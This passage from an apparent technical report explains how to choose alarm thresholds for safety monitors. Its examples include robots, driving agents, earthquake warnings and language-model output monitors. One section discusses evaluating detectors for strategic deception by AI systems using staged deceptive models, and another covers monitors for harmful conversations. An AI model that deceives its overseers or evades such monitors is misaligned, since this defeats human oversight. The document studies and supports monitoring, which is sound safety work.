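Keeping a running total of the scores can also give earlier warning without adding false alarms. With one false alarm per 741 checks, the monitor in the table takes 6.3 checks to detect a lasting danger, while a CUSUM detector, which keeps such a total, takes about 3.3. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same frequency of false alarms, assuming independent observations and a shift of known size. If the designer expects a shift of one standard deviation and the real one is half that, the total does not rise on average,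 and detection takes roughly four times as long.

### Working backwards from the time needed to respond

When a danger grows at a known rate, the operator can calculate the latest usable threshold directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, do this for a robot's localisation error, the distance between where the robot calculates it is and where it really is. Dust on a sensor can make this error grow gradually. Their rule is:

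latest threshold = limit − measurement error − (fastest growth × time needed to respond)

In their example, the error must not exceed 0.50 m, it grows by at most 0.02 m a day, and maintenance takes up to seven days. The error could grow by 0.14 m during maintenance, so, ignoring measurement error, the robot must raise an alarm by the time the error reaches 0.36 m. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the repair could come too late.

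The threshold must also be above the range of normal operation, which in this example extends to 0.10 m. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.36 m is therefore usable. A threshold of 0.20 m would give 15 days' warning, but the eight spare days are useful only if the operator can act on them.

If the error grows by 0.08 m a day, it can increase by 0.56 m in seven days, which is more than the whole limit, so no threshold works. Moving the threshold only trades constant false alarms for late warnings. Yang and colleagues treat this as a design fault, which the operator can correct by slowing the growth, responding faster or restricting where the robot works. If the response takes three days, for example, a threshold of 0.26 m is low enough.

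The calculation is only as accurate as the growth rate it uses. A rate estimated from a few weeks of operation may not be the fastest possible. Sudden faults need separate protection. Lead time is also hard to check in service because, after a successful repair, no one can see when the error would have reached the limit. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking it with controlled tests or well-supported predictions.

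### Raising an alarm on a predicted danger

Some monitors predict where the current situation will lead. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), these monitors warn earlier, but their value depends on how accurate the predictive model is and how long it takes to run.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for driving software and AI agents. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often one combination of facts leads to another. It can then calculate the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, such as a stove left unattended for more than ten minutes. It can therefore raise an alarm as the robot leaves the kitchen, before anything unsafe has happened.

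Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. They define the threshold as the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, so a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to a 70% probability of danger. The table gives the average warning time in seconds.

| What went wrong | Alarm at 70% danger | Alarm at 50% danger | Alarm at 30% danger |
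|---|---|---|---|
| Did not stop for a yellow light | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Did not stop for a red light (scenario 2) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Did not stop for a red light (scenario 4) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.2 |
| Did not stop for a red light (scenario 5) | 6.2 | 9.3 | 21.1 |
| Collision (scenario 3) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 23.9 |
| Collision (scenario 6) | 12.6 | 23.0 | 38.7 |
| Did not give way in a traffic jam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
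| **False-alarm rate on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

Lowering the threshold from 70% to 30% lengthened ProbGuard's average warning from 7 seconds to 18, though it gained no time in three of the seven scenarios. But at 30%, ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms no longer distinguished dangerous runs from safe ones. Longer warnings alone don't show that a monitor is useful, since a device that sounded at the start of every drive would give even longer ones.

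The 70% threshold produced no false alarms and, by Wang and colleagues' count, detected every violation. But three of its warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest gave 0.01 seconds, while calculating the probability takes about 0.1 seconds. Counting only warnings that leave time to brake would give a lower detection rate. The probabilities are also rough, because Wang and colleagues built each model from 30 recorded runs. For driving, by their analysis, a model would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points.

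An early alarm can allow a milder response than halting the agent. Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older language model. Without a monitor, 41% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 59% of tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a 10% probability of danger, 3% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 10% of tasks. When ProbGuard warned the agent at the same threshold and let it change its plan, 14% of runs became unsafe and the agent completed 48% of tasks.

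### A threshold that changes during an episode

When the false-alarm rate is fixed per check, the total still grows with the length of the episode. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits the total directly. The paper's monitor checks a barrier certificate, a formula that gives each state of a robot a danger value. If the certificate is valid, this value does not rise on average, and its starting level is an upper limit on the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region. A certificate learned from data may be wrong, or become wrong when conditions change.

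The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the danger value will rise. After each step, it updates its score:

new score = old score × (1 + stake × rise in danger value)

The monitor sets each stake using only past observations. If the certificate is valid, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per episode, however many checks the episode contains. A threshold of 10 limits it to 10%.

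Cao and colleagues then let the threshold vary over the episode. Starting it low helps give early warning, while starting it high helps avoid alarms over brief disturbances, such as a drone's wobble after take-off. They tested three versions on a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. An alarm locked the arm in place. Without this stop, the arm left its safe region in 46% of 180 faulty runs.

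| Threshold over the episode | Maximum chance of a false alarm | Faulty runs that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 11% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 22% |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 36% |

Starting with a low threshold halved the number of unsafe runs compared with a constant threshold, but it weakened the guarantee on false alarms. Cao and colleagues prove that a threshold fixed in advance cannot guarantee a false-alarm chance of 10% or less in every case if it drops below 10 at any step. In practice, false alarms can be much rarer than the guaranteed maximum. On a simple simulated system with a valid certificate, the version that started low had a guaranteed maximum of 13.6%, but its measured false-alarm rate was 3.5% even from the worst starting point.

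In one run with a fault, the monitor raised an alarm at step 154. If the alarm had not stopped the arm, it would have left its safe region at step 206. In other runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Such fast failures need a separate safeguard or stronger evidence per step.

The guarantee also covers only one episode at a time. Over 100 episodes, a 5% chance in each could make at least one false alarm nearly certain. To keep the overall chance to 5%, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing that 5% among the episodes, which here would raise the constant threshold from 20 to 2,000 and delay real alarms.

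### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake warning systems have to make this trade within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review the evidence. Sensors near the source detect the first waves, and a computer estimates how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere and alerts people before the stronger waves arrive. But a large earthquake takes time to grow, and at first it can look like a small one. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* gives a hypothetical case in which an immediate alert provides up to 48 seconds of warning, while waiting until the size is clearer leaves 8 seconds.

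Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that people who choose to be alerted to weaker expected shaking get longer warnings on average. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* that the gain depends heavily on where people are. They replayed recordings of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through EPIC, one of the algorithms in ShakeAlert, the warning system for the US West Coast, and added realistic delays in delivering alerts to phones. They compared thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 on the Modified Mercalli scale, where 3 is weak shaking and 8 is severe.

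EPIC issued its first alert 4.6 seconds after the magnitude 7.8 earthquake began, when it estimated a magnitude of 5.6. Its magnitude estimate never exceeded 6.7. In Antakya, far from where the earthquake started, shaking reached at least 9 on the scale. A threshold of 3 or 4 would have given the city about 35 seconds of warning, but a threshold of 5 would have produced no alert there because EPIC never estimated that the city's shaking would reach 5. Across the whole earthquake, a threshold of 5 would have missed 52% of people who experienced shaking of 7.

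Closer to where the earthquake started, the threshold made almost no difference. Gaziantep would have received about 5 seconds of warning in all three cases, less than the median 9 seconds people need to drop, take cover and hold on. The highest threshold gave slightly more warning there, because alerts arrive faster when the system sends fewer.

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 increased the longest warning from about 50 seconds to 110, but the people who gained the extra time were far away and felt weak shaking. Marcou and colleagues conclude that California's phone alerts would warn of damaging shaking in large earthquakes just as well with a threshold of 4 as with the current 3. They acknowledge that the thresholds were lowered after the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, when people in Los Angeles who had felt light shaking complained that they had received no alert.

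*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes to estimate how many false alerts a low threshold would cause. It assumed an ideal system that knows each earthquake's size and location immediately. Even this system makes mistakes, because shaking at a given place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about two. The table is for a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity. Its last column assumes that the damage costs 100 times as much as the protective action. Some of the figures follow from the model's formula.

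| Alert if probability of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Avoidable losses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% |

Even this ideal system misses most of the damaging earthquakes when it alerts only at a 50% probability or higher. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, so most of the damaging shaking comes from small ones that happen to shake a place unusually hard.

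At the 5% threshold, about four alerts in five are false, yet the user saves almost three times as much as at 50%. The expected-cost rule would set the threshold even lower, at 1%. A threshold this low suits someone who only has to get under a desk, but not a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

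## What counts as a false alarm when the monitor detects uncertainty?

The monitors described so far score signs of the danger itself, such as heat, shaking or a robot's position error. Many monitors for AI models instead score how unsure the model is, so that a person or a backup can take over when the score is high. Uncertainty is only indirect evidence of danger, because an unsure model may still be right and a wrong answer may do no harm. So whether an alarm is false depends on what the monitor was meant to catch.

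### How monitors measure uncertainty

A monitor can detect uncertainty by sampling several outputs for the same input and measuring how much they disagree. Variance is the simplest measure, but it can mislead. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, its samples may form two very different groups of good movements, which makes the variance large. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) instead uses entropy, which measures how widely the samples scatter over small cells of space. The entropy is 1 bit if 32 samples split equally between two cells. It rises to 5 bits if every sample falls into a different cell, which suggests that the robot has no clear plan.

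Another method measures how far an input is from the training data. To do this, Römer and colleagues use observations from successful runs to train one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose random initial weights stay fixed. The score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which widens on unfamiliar observations.

A monitor can also predict errors directly. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network that uses a robot model's internal activations to estimate how likely the robot is to fail. Training it requires recorded failures, whereas the two scores of Römer and colleagues require only successes. For a classifier, a substitute that takes little compute is the probability it gives its top answer, with a lower probability counting as a higher score.

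### Lack of knowledge and noise

A model has epistemic uncertainty when it has seen too few similar cases, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the case itself, such as a blurred image that fits two diagnoses equally well. More training data would not reduce this kind, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something else about the case might.

A common way to separate the two is to train several versions of a model and compare their predictions. Entropy again measures uncertainty, with 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50–50 one:

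entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between versions

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average entropy represents noise, and the disagreement represents lack of knowledge. Suppose the versions estimate the probability that a mole is cancerous. If they all give 50%, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is noise. If half give 0% and half give 100%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but all of it is lack of knowledge.

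An early warning based on uncertainty should mainly catch cases where the model lacks knowledge. If well-trained versions of the model disagree about the probability of danger, their average is a poor guide, and a person who knows more than the model may be able to settle the case. If they all put the probability at 50%, the operator can apply the expected-cost rule to it without a separate measure of uncertainty. Uncertainty that comes from noise warrants its own alarm mainly when the response will produce new evidence, as a biopsy does.

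Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is unreliable in practice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language models, considers a case like the contradictory mole predictions. The lack of knowledge is as large as it can be when measured by disagreement, but close to zero when measured by the number of models that still fit the data, because only two remain.

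The versions also disagree less as they learn from more familiar data, even though a novel input remains just as novel. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which became worse at detecting other kinds of image as its training set grew.

### One threshold, three false-alarm rates

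Suppose a warehouse robot picks up 1,000 parcels. For each one, a monitor samples five possible grips and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a fixed amount. Nobody acts on the alarms during this test. Engineers later sample 500 grips per parcel to check whether the robot's model was uncertain, and they record whether the robot dropped the parcel and whether the contents broke.

| What happened | Parcels | Alarms |
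|---|---|---|
| Unsure, dropped, contents broke | 10 | 8 |
| Unsure, dropped, no damage | 30 | 24 |
| Unsure, not dropped | 60 | 48 |
| Sure, dropped, contents broke | 5 | 0 |
| Sure, dropped, no damage | 15 | 1 |
| Sure, not dropped | 880 | 19 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** |

An engineer testing the monitor might call an alarm false if the model was not in fact unsure. Someone responsible for the robot's performance might call it false if the robot held on to the parcel, and an insurer might do so if nothing broke. Each definition changes which parcels count as unsafe, and so changes both rates:

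| An alarm is real if | Unsafe cases | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model was unsure | 100 | 80% | 2.2% | 80% |
| The robot dropped the parcel | 60 | 55% | 7.1% | 33% |
| The contents broke | 15 | 53% | 9.3% | 8% |

Every row has the same threshold and the same 100 alarms, but the operating point moves down and to the right on the ROC plot. Under the bell-curve model, d′ is about 2.9, 1.6 and 1.4 for the three rows.

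To choose a threshold, the operator needs a definition of a false alarm that matches the harm in the cost ratio. If the ratio compares needless checks with breakages, the operator needs the bottom row. But that row contains only 15 unsafe cases, and whether a dropped parcel breaks is partly luck. Counting drops gives a steadier estimate, which the operator can combine with the share of drops that cause damage. The top row helps test whether five samples are enough to detect uncertainty.

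Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, not the novel inputs. They calculated how an imaginary perfect novelty detector would perform on 27 sets of unusual images with two neural networks. Even when the unusual images showed objects the network had never learned, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse on distorted images and on images altered to fool the network.

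A perfect novelty detector can still reject many correct answers. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening a set of photographs reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. If the brightened photographs count as novel, the detector flags all of them, and 80% of those alarms reject a correct answer.

### When acting on the alarm prevents the harm

Now suppose a worker checks the grip after every alarm and none of the flagged parcels falls, so the eight breakages that the monitor caught no longer happen. The records then contain seven breakages, all without an alarm, and 100 alarms with no breakage. The recorded true-positive rate is 0% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, although the monitor has prevented more than half of all breakages. An operator who relied on these records would raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, and the breakages would return. A detector retrained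 on the same records would learn to treat the most dangerous grips as safe.

Developers can avoid this problem by labeling cases in which nobody intervened. *SAFE* let every robot run finish, then asked people to mark on video when they would have taken over. Some of these judgments were difficult because a frozen robot may recover or stay stuck.

In a simulator, researchers can compare what happens with and without an intervention. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of simulated robots at regular intervals, then restarted them from the same state both ways. Their results show that whether a run would have failed without an intervention is a matter of probability. In 14 of 66 failed runs by one robot model, there was a moment from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding if it carried on with small random disturbances.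 An alarm at such a moment would count as real because the run later failed, even though success was at least as likely as failure at the time.

Outside a simulator, an operator can ignore a random sample of alarms and see what happens, but only where the possible harm is minor. Where the harm could be serious, an expert usually judges each case instead, without knowing whether there was an alarm.

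### The false-alarm rate at a 95% true-positive rate

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, who build detectors of unfamiliar inputs, often report a single figure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. This figure has opposite meanings depending on whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs count as positive.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then reports the share of novel inputs that the detector also accepts. In this report's terms, that is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this definition. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting anomalies in systems that learn by trial and error, instead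 counts anomalies as positive. It reports the share of normal cases that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies.

For the monitor in the worked example, both definitions give 36%, because its two bell curves are equally wide. The thresholds are far apart, however:

| What is held at 95% | Threshold | Unsafe states caught (of 10) | False alarms | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
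| Safe checks without an alarm | 1.64 | 6.4 | 500 | 275 |
| Unsafe checks with an alarm | 0.36 | 9.5 | 3,609 | 3,600 |

The implied cost ratios differ by a factor of 13. When the curves are not equally wide, the figures differ too. The alternative monitor described earlier, whose unsafe scores vary twice as widely, would get 22% under the 2017 definition and 55% under the one in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

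Under either definition, the 95% is a convention that isn't based on the harm of a miss or a false alarm, or on the base rate of novel inputs. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports the figure together with a "detection error" that assumes equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, which is rarely true in use. The figure also doesn't measure whether the model would have been wrong on the inputs that the detector flags.

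The figure is still more informative than the area under the ROC curve for anyone who plans to operate near that point. *Can We Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports that most evaluations of neural-network monitors use threshold-free measures and that few researchers have studied how to choose a threshold.

### Robots that detect their own failures

Römer and colleagues tested the two uncertainty scores in their system, FIPER, on robots that had learned tasks by imitating people. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped block, while real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. In many of the 1,540 test runs, the researchers changed the objects or their starting positions.

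Whether a run was familiar did not reliably predict whether it would succeed. In the sorting task, 11% of familiar runs failed and 57% of altered runs succeeded. At these rates, a perfect novelty detector, which flags every altered run and no familiar ones, would catch 92% of failures but also flag 66% of successful runs. In the T-shaped block task, 60% of familiar runs failed, so the same detector would catch only about 54% of failures.

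FIPER therefore raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the planned movements are scattered. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that needs only one of the two signs, and tried three kinds of threshold for each. One is constant during a run. The "whole-run" threshold varies over time and is set so that a chosen share of successful runs should finish without an alarm. The "moment-by-moment" threshold applies that share separately at each point, which makes it lower. The table gives averages over the five tasks, with alarm times as a share of the longest run allowed.

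| Signs needed | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Whole-run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Moment-by-moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Whole-run | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either | Moment-by-moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

When the monitor requires both signs before raising an alarm, switching from the whole-run to the moment-by-moment threshold catches 19 more of every 100 failures but also flags 19 more of every 100 successful runs. Beyond that, accepting more false alarms mainly makes warnings come earlier. Römer and colleagues consider this worthwhile in surgery, where a failure could injure someone, but not in a warehouse where a misplaced object is harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

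More than half of the simulated runs failed. If only 1% had failed, about 2.6% of alarms would be real at the threshold that catches 91% of failures. The tests also measure task failure rather than harm. For example, a run that leaves a T-shaped block covering 89% of its target counts as a failure, because the rule requires 90%.

*SAFE* compares different kinds of uncertainty score on robot models that follow written instructions. On a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, and kept three tasks out of the detector's training. On those three, scores based on the robot model's confidence in its own outputs had areas under the ROC curve between 0.46 and 0.54, about what chance would give. The best distance score reached 0.60, and SAFE's learned failure score reached 0.64. On the tasks used in training, the learned score reached 0.87. In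 simulation, it averaged 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best distance score and 0.71 for the best measure of disagreement.

These results favour a score that learns from failures, but the gap between old and new tasks is large. The false-alarm rate also changes with the task. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor modelled on SAFE to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 26.5% of successful runs in later tests.

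### How readily should a monitor flag uncertainty?

A low threshold is easiest to justify when responding to a warning takes little effort. In the parcel example, 100 checks prevent eight breakages, so the monitor is worthwhile if one breakage is worse than 12.5 checks. A quick look at a grip probably meets that standard easily, and a second opinion on a medical scan might too.

Overconfidence is another reason for a low threshold. Suppose an alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is at least 2%. If a model estimates a 1% chance of error in cases where it is wrong 5% of the time, a 2% threshold will miss all of those cases. An operator who suspects overconfidence but lacks the data to correct the estimates can lower the threshold as a precaution.

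The main objection is that uncertainty may have little to do with danger. Li and colleagues point out that photographs containing several objects make image classifiers uncertain about which one to name, even though such photographs are common in the training data. A low threshold flags many of these ordinary cases. Conversely, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as one or the other with high confidence, because it was never trained to recognise images that show neither.

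Li and colleagues measured how often this happens with 14 image classifiers. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, scores based on the classifier's confidence missed more than 60% of novel images on average. Scores for pictures of striped textures had almost the same distribution as scores for familiar images, so lowering the threshold would flag both at about the same rate, which is no better than choosing images at random.

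However, someone who wants to catch wrong answers would not count every such case as a miss. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was just as confident on a new collection of sentences. The new collection posed the same kind of question, so the model may have answered much of it correctly.

An operator can settle the matter for a particular model by measuring how many of its errors raise an alarm, including the errors it makes confidently. In the parcel example, five of the 15 breakages happened when the model was confident, and none of those five raised an alarm. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag many of the 880 parcels that the robot gripped confidently and well. A slip sensor would probably catch more of them with far fewer false alarms.

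## How can a threshold be set when unsafe states are rare?

The worked example has so far assumed that the operator knows the monitor's ROC curve exactly, but a real operator has to estimate it from labelled cases, few of which are unsafe. A week of the worked monitor's checks contains 9,990 safe cases and 10 unsafe ones. If the monitor flags 227 of the safe cases, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is 2.0% to 2.6%. If it catches 5 of the 10 unsafe cases, the 95% interval for its true-positive rate is much wider, from 19% to 81%.

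Some dangers have hardly any real cases to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this is true of strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give people a false belief to achieve something. Researchers therefore stage examples, but the labels on these are doubtful. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be carrying out a learned reflex, and one told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model treats as true, so an apparent lie may not be one.

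A detector that catches every staged case of deception may have learned to recognise role play instead. Its true-positive rate applies to real deception only if real cases produce similar scores, and nobody can check that without real cases. Smith and colleagues discuss several ways to address this problem, such as taking labels from the model's written reasoning. They expect these to help but not to be enough.

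### What a test without misses can prove

Suppose a monitor catches all n unsafe cases in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, provided n is above 30. For smaller tests, the first formula gives the exact answer. A monitor that catches 10 unsafe cases out of 10 could still have a miss rate of 26%.

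Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 unsafe cases without a single miss. One miss raises the number to 473, and two raise it to 628. At the worked monitor's base rate, collecting 300 unsafe cases means labelling about 300,000 checks, or 30 weeks of operation. Labelling only the checks that raised an alarm would take much less work but would never reveal a miss. The cases must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of the same ten attacks provide little more evidence than the ten attacks themselves.

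The upper limit can show that a rate is low, but it is a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in a decision calculation to be cautious can backfire. Suppose 1,000 labelled checks contain no unsafe state, so the upper limit on the base rate is 0.3%, but the true base rate is 0.1%. At a cost ratio of 100, an operator who uses 0.3% in the expected-cost rule would set the threshold for the monitor in the worked example at 1.60 instead of 2.15, which would raise false alarms from 157 to about 550 per 10,000 checks. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the data with whatever else is known about the rate, such as experience with similar systems.

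### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold directly from a calibration set, a collection of labelled cases kept aside for this purpose, so that an error rate stays within a target on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Conformal Risk Control*. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to set alarms on the output of language models. To limit misses, it works as follows:

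1. Collect n unsafe cases that played no part in training the monitor, and calculate their scores.
2. Choose a target miss rate, ε.
3. For each possible threshold, count the calibration cases that score below it. These are the misses.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 stands for the next unsafe case, whose score nobody knows yet, so the rule counts it as a miss. The guarantee depends on that case coming from the same source as the calibration cases. If it does, its score is equally likely to rank lowest among all the cases, second lowest, and so on. With 99 calibration cases and the threshold at their lowest score, the next case has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed.

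This argument doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) shows that when each case is either caught or missed, the method amounts to sorting the scores and taking a percentile. To limit false alarms instead, the operator uses safe cases and picks the lowest threshold for which (false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

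Even with no misses, the left side of the rule is 1 / (n + 1), so a target of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 cases. A target of 1% requires 99, and a target of 5% requires 19. With fewer cases, the monitor can meet the target only by raising an alarm at every check. The monitor in the worked example would collect 99 safe cases in under two hours, but would take about ten weeks to collect 99 unsafe ones.

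With exactly 99 unsafe cases and a 1% target, the monitor in the worked example would flag about 68% of safe checks on average. An operator who knew the curves exactly would still flag 63%, so most of these false alarms come from the ambitious target. The shortage of data adds about 5 percentage points.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tested the approach on robots and cars. They found that a calibration set about 1.5 times the minimum size was enough in practice, which is about 30 unsafe cases for a 5% miss target. On one real driving dataset with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, a system that warned when other vehicles got too close met its miss targets with a false-alarm rate well below 1%. For a robot that picks up objects, a 5% miss target led to false alarms on 11% of good grips, and a 10% target led to false alarms on 4%.

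They then replaced the grip score with random numbers. The monitor still met its target for misses, but only by flagging 90% to 95% of good grips. Meeting the target is therefore no evidence that a monitor can distinguish unsafe states from safe ones, so reports of the miss rate should include the false-alarm rate.

The rule for misses uses only unsafe cases, so the base rate does not affect it. Developers can therefore collect extra unsafe cases without weakening the guarantee, as long as these resemble the unsafe cases that occur in use.

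### Average and high-probability guarantees

Conformal risk control limits the average miss rate across the calibration sets an operator might have collected, but the operator has only one, and the miss rate for that set can exceed the target. With 99 unsafe cases and a 1% target, about 37% of calibration sets give a threshold that misses more than 1% of unsafe states, and about 5% give one that misses more than 3%.

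More data reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in gut images so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. They used 1,000 calibration images and repeated the test with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The average miss rate was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so the rate must have exceeded 10% in many of the divisions.

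A stricter version, which Schirmer and colleagues also test, controls the risk of an unlucky calibration set. The operator picks a confidence level, such as 95%, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at each threshold. The rule is then to choose the highest threshold whose upper limit is no more than ε. At most 5% of calibration sets will produce a threshold that breaks the target. If a threshold misses none of the calibration cases, its upper limit is the 3/n bound, so the minimum number of cases is about three times as large:

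| Target miss rate | Unsafe cases needed, average guarantee | Unsafe cases needed, 95% confidence | Checks to collect the larger number at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 3 million |

With the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use, the stricter guarantee requires only 299 cases for a 1% target at 95% confidence, if there are no misses. The formula from Luo and colleagues, in which the number of cases grows with 1/ε², would require about 15,000. Their number is higher because the formula uses a general bound that does not account for how little a measured rate varies when it is close to zero.

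Both guarantees treat all unsafe cases as one group, so a driver-warning system could miss 5% of dangers overall but 30% of those in heavy rain. Misses can also come in clusters, because one unusual situation may cause the monitor to miss many dangers in a row. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet.

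### Tests on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor scores each step of a language model's answer and raises an alarm at the first step whose score crosses the threshold. They calibrate the threshold on whole answers, so the target limits false alarms per answer, however many steps the answer has.

In the mathematics test, an answer was unsafe if it was wrong. Two older language models attempted a standard set of problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right, and Mistral-7B got 26%. A separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step. The tests on harmful content used two collections. The first, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, which were scored by a small model trained on the same collection to detect harm as the text appears. The second contains longer conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. Llama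 Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored those.

Both versions of the method kept the false-alarm rate within its target in every test, although the average version guarantees this only on average. The average version caught somewhat more wrong answers because its threshold is lower. On FineHarm, the monitors caught nearly all harmful replies at the targets that allowed more false alarms, but with Llama Guard they never caught as many as 80%.

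Schirmer and colleagues compared these simple thresholds with e-valuators, a more complex method that learns how the scores of right and wrong answers differ at each step. On mathematics, the e-valuators caught more wrong answers, but later. The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through the answer on average. The average delay counts only the wrong answers that a monitor catches, so the e-valuators' average would be longer if their additional catches were mistakes that showed only near the end.

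The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a false-alarm target of 30% on Mistral's answers, the monitors caught more than 90% of wrong answers when the separate model supplied the scores. They caught about 50% when the score was Mistral's own confidence in the words it wrote, which takes almost no computation. The guarantee on false alarms was the same in both cases, so an operator who calibrates only on safe cases, because they are plentiful, still needs unsafe cases to measure how many dangers the monitor misses.

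A 30% target for the false-alarm rate is also far too high when dangers are rare. Mistral got 74% of the problems wrong, so about 90% of the alarms from the better score would be real. At the much lower base rate in the worked monitor example, the same catch and false-alarm rates would produce about 3,000 false alarms for every 9 catches.

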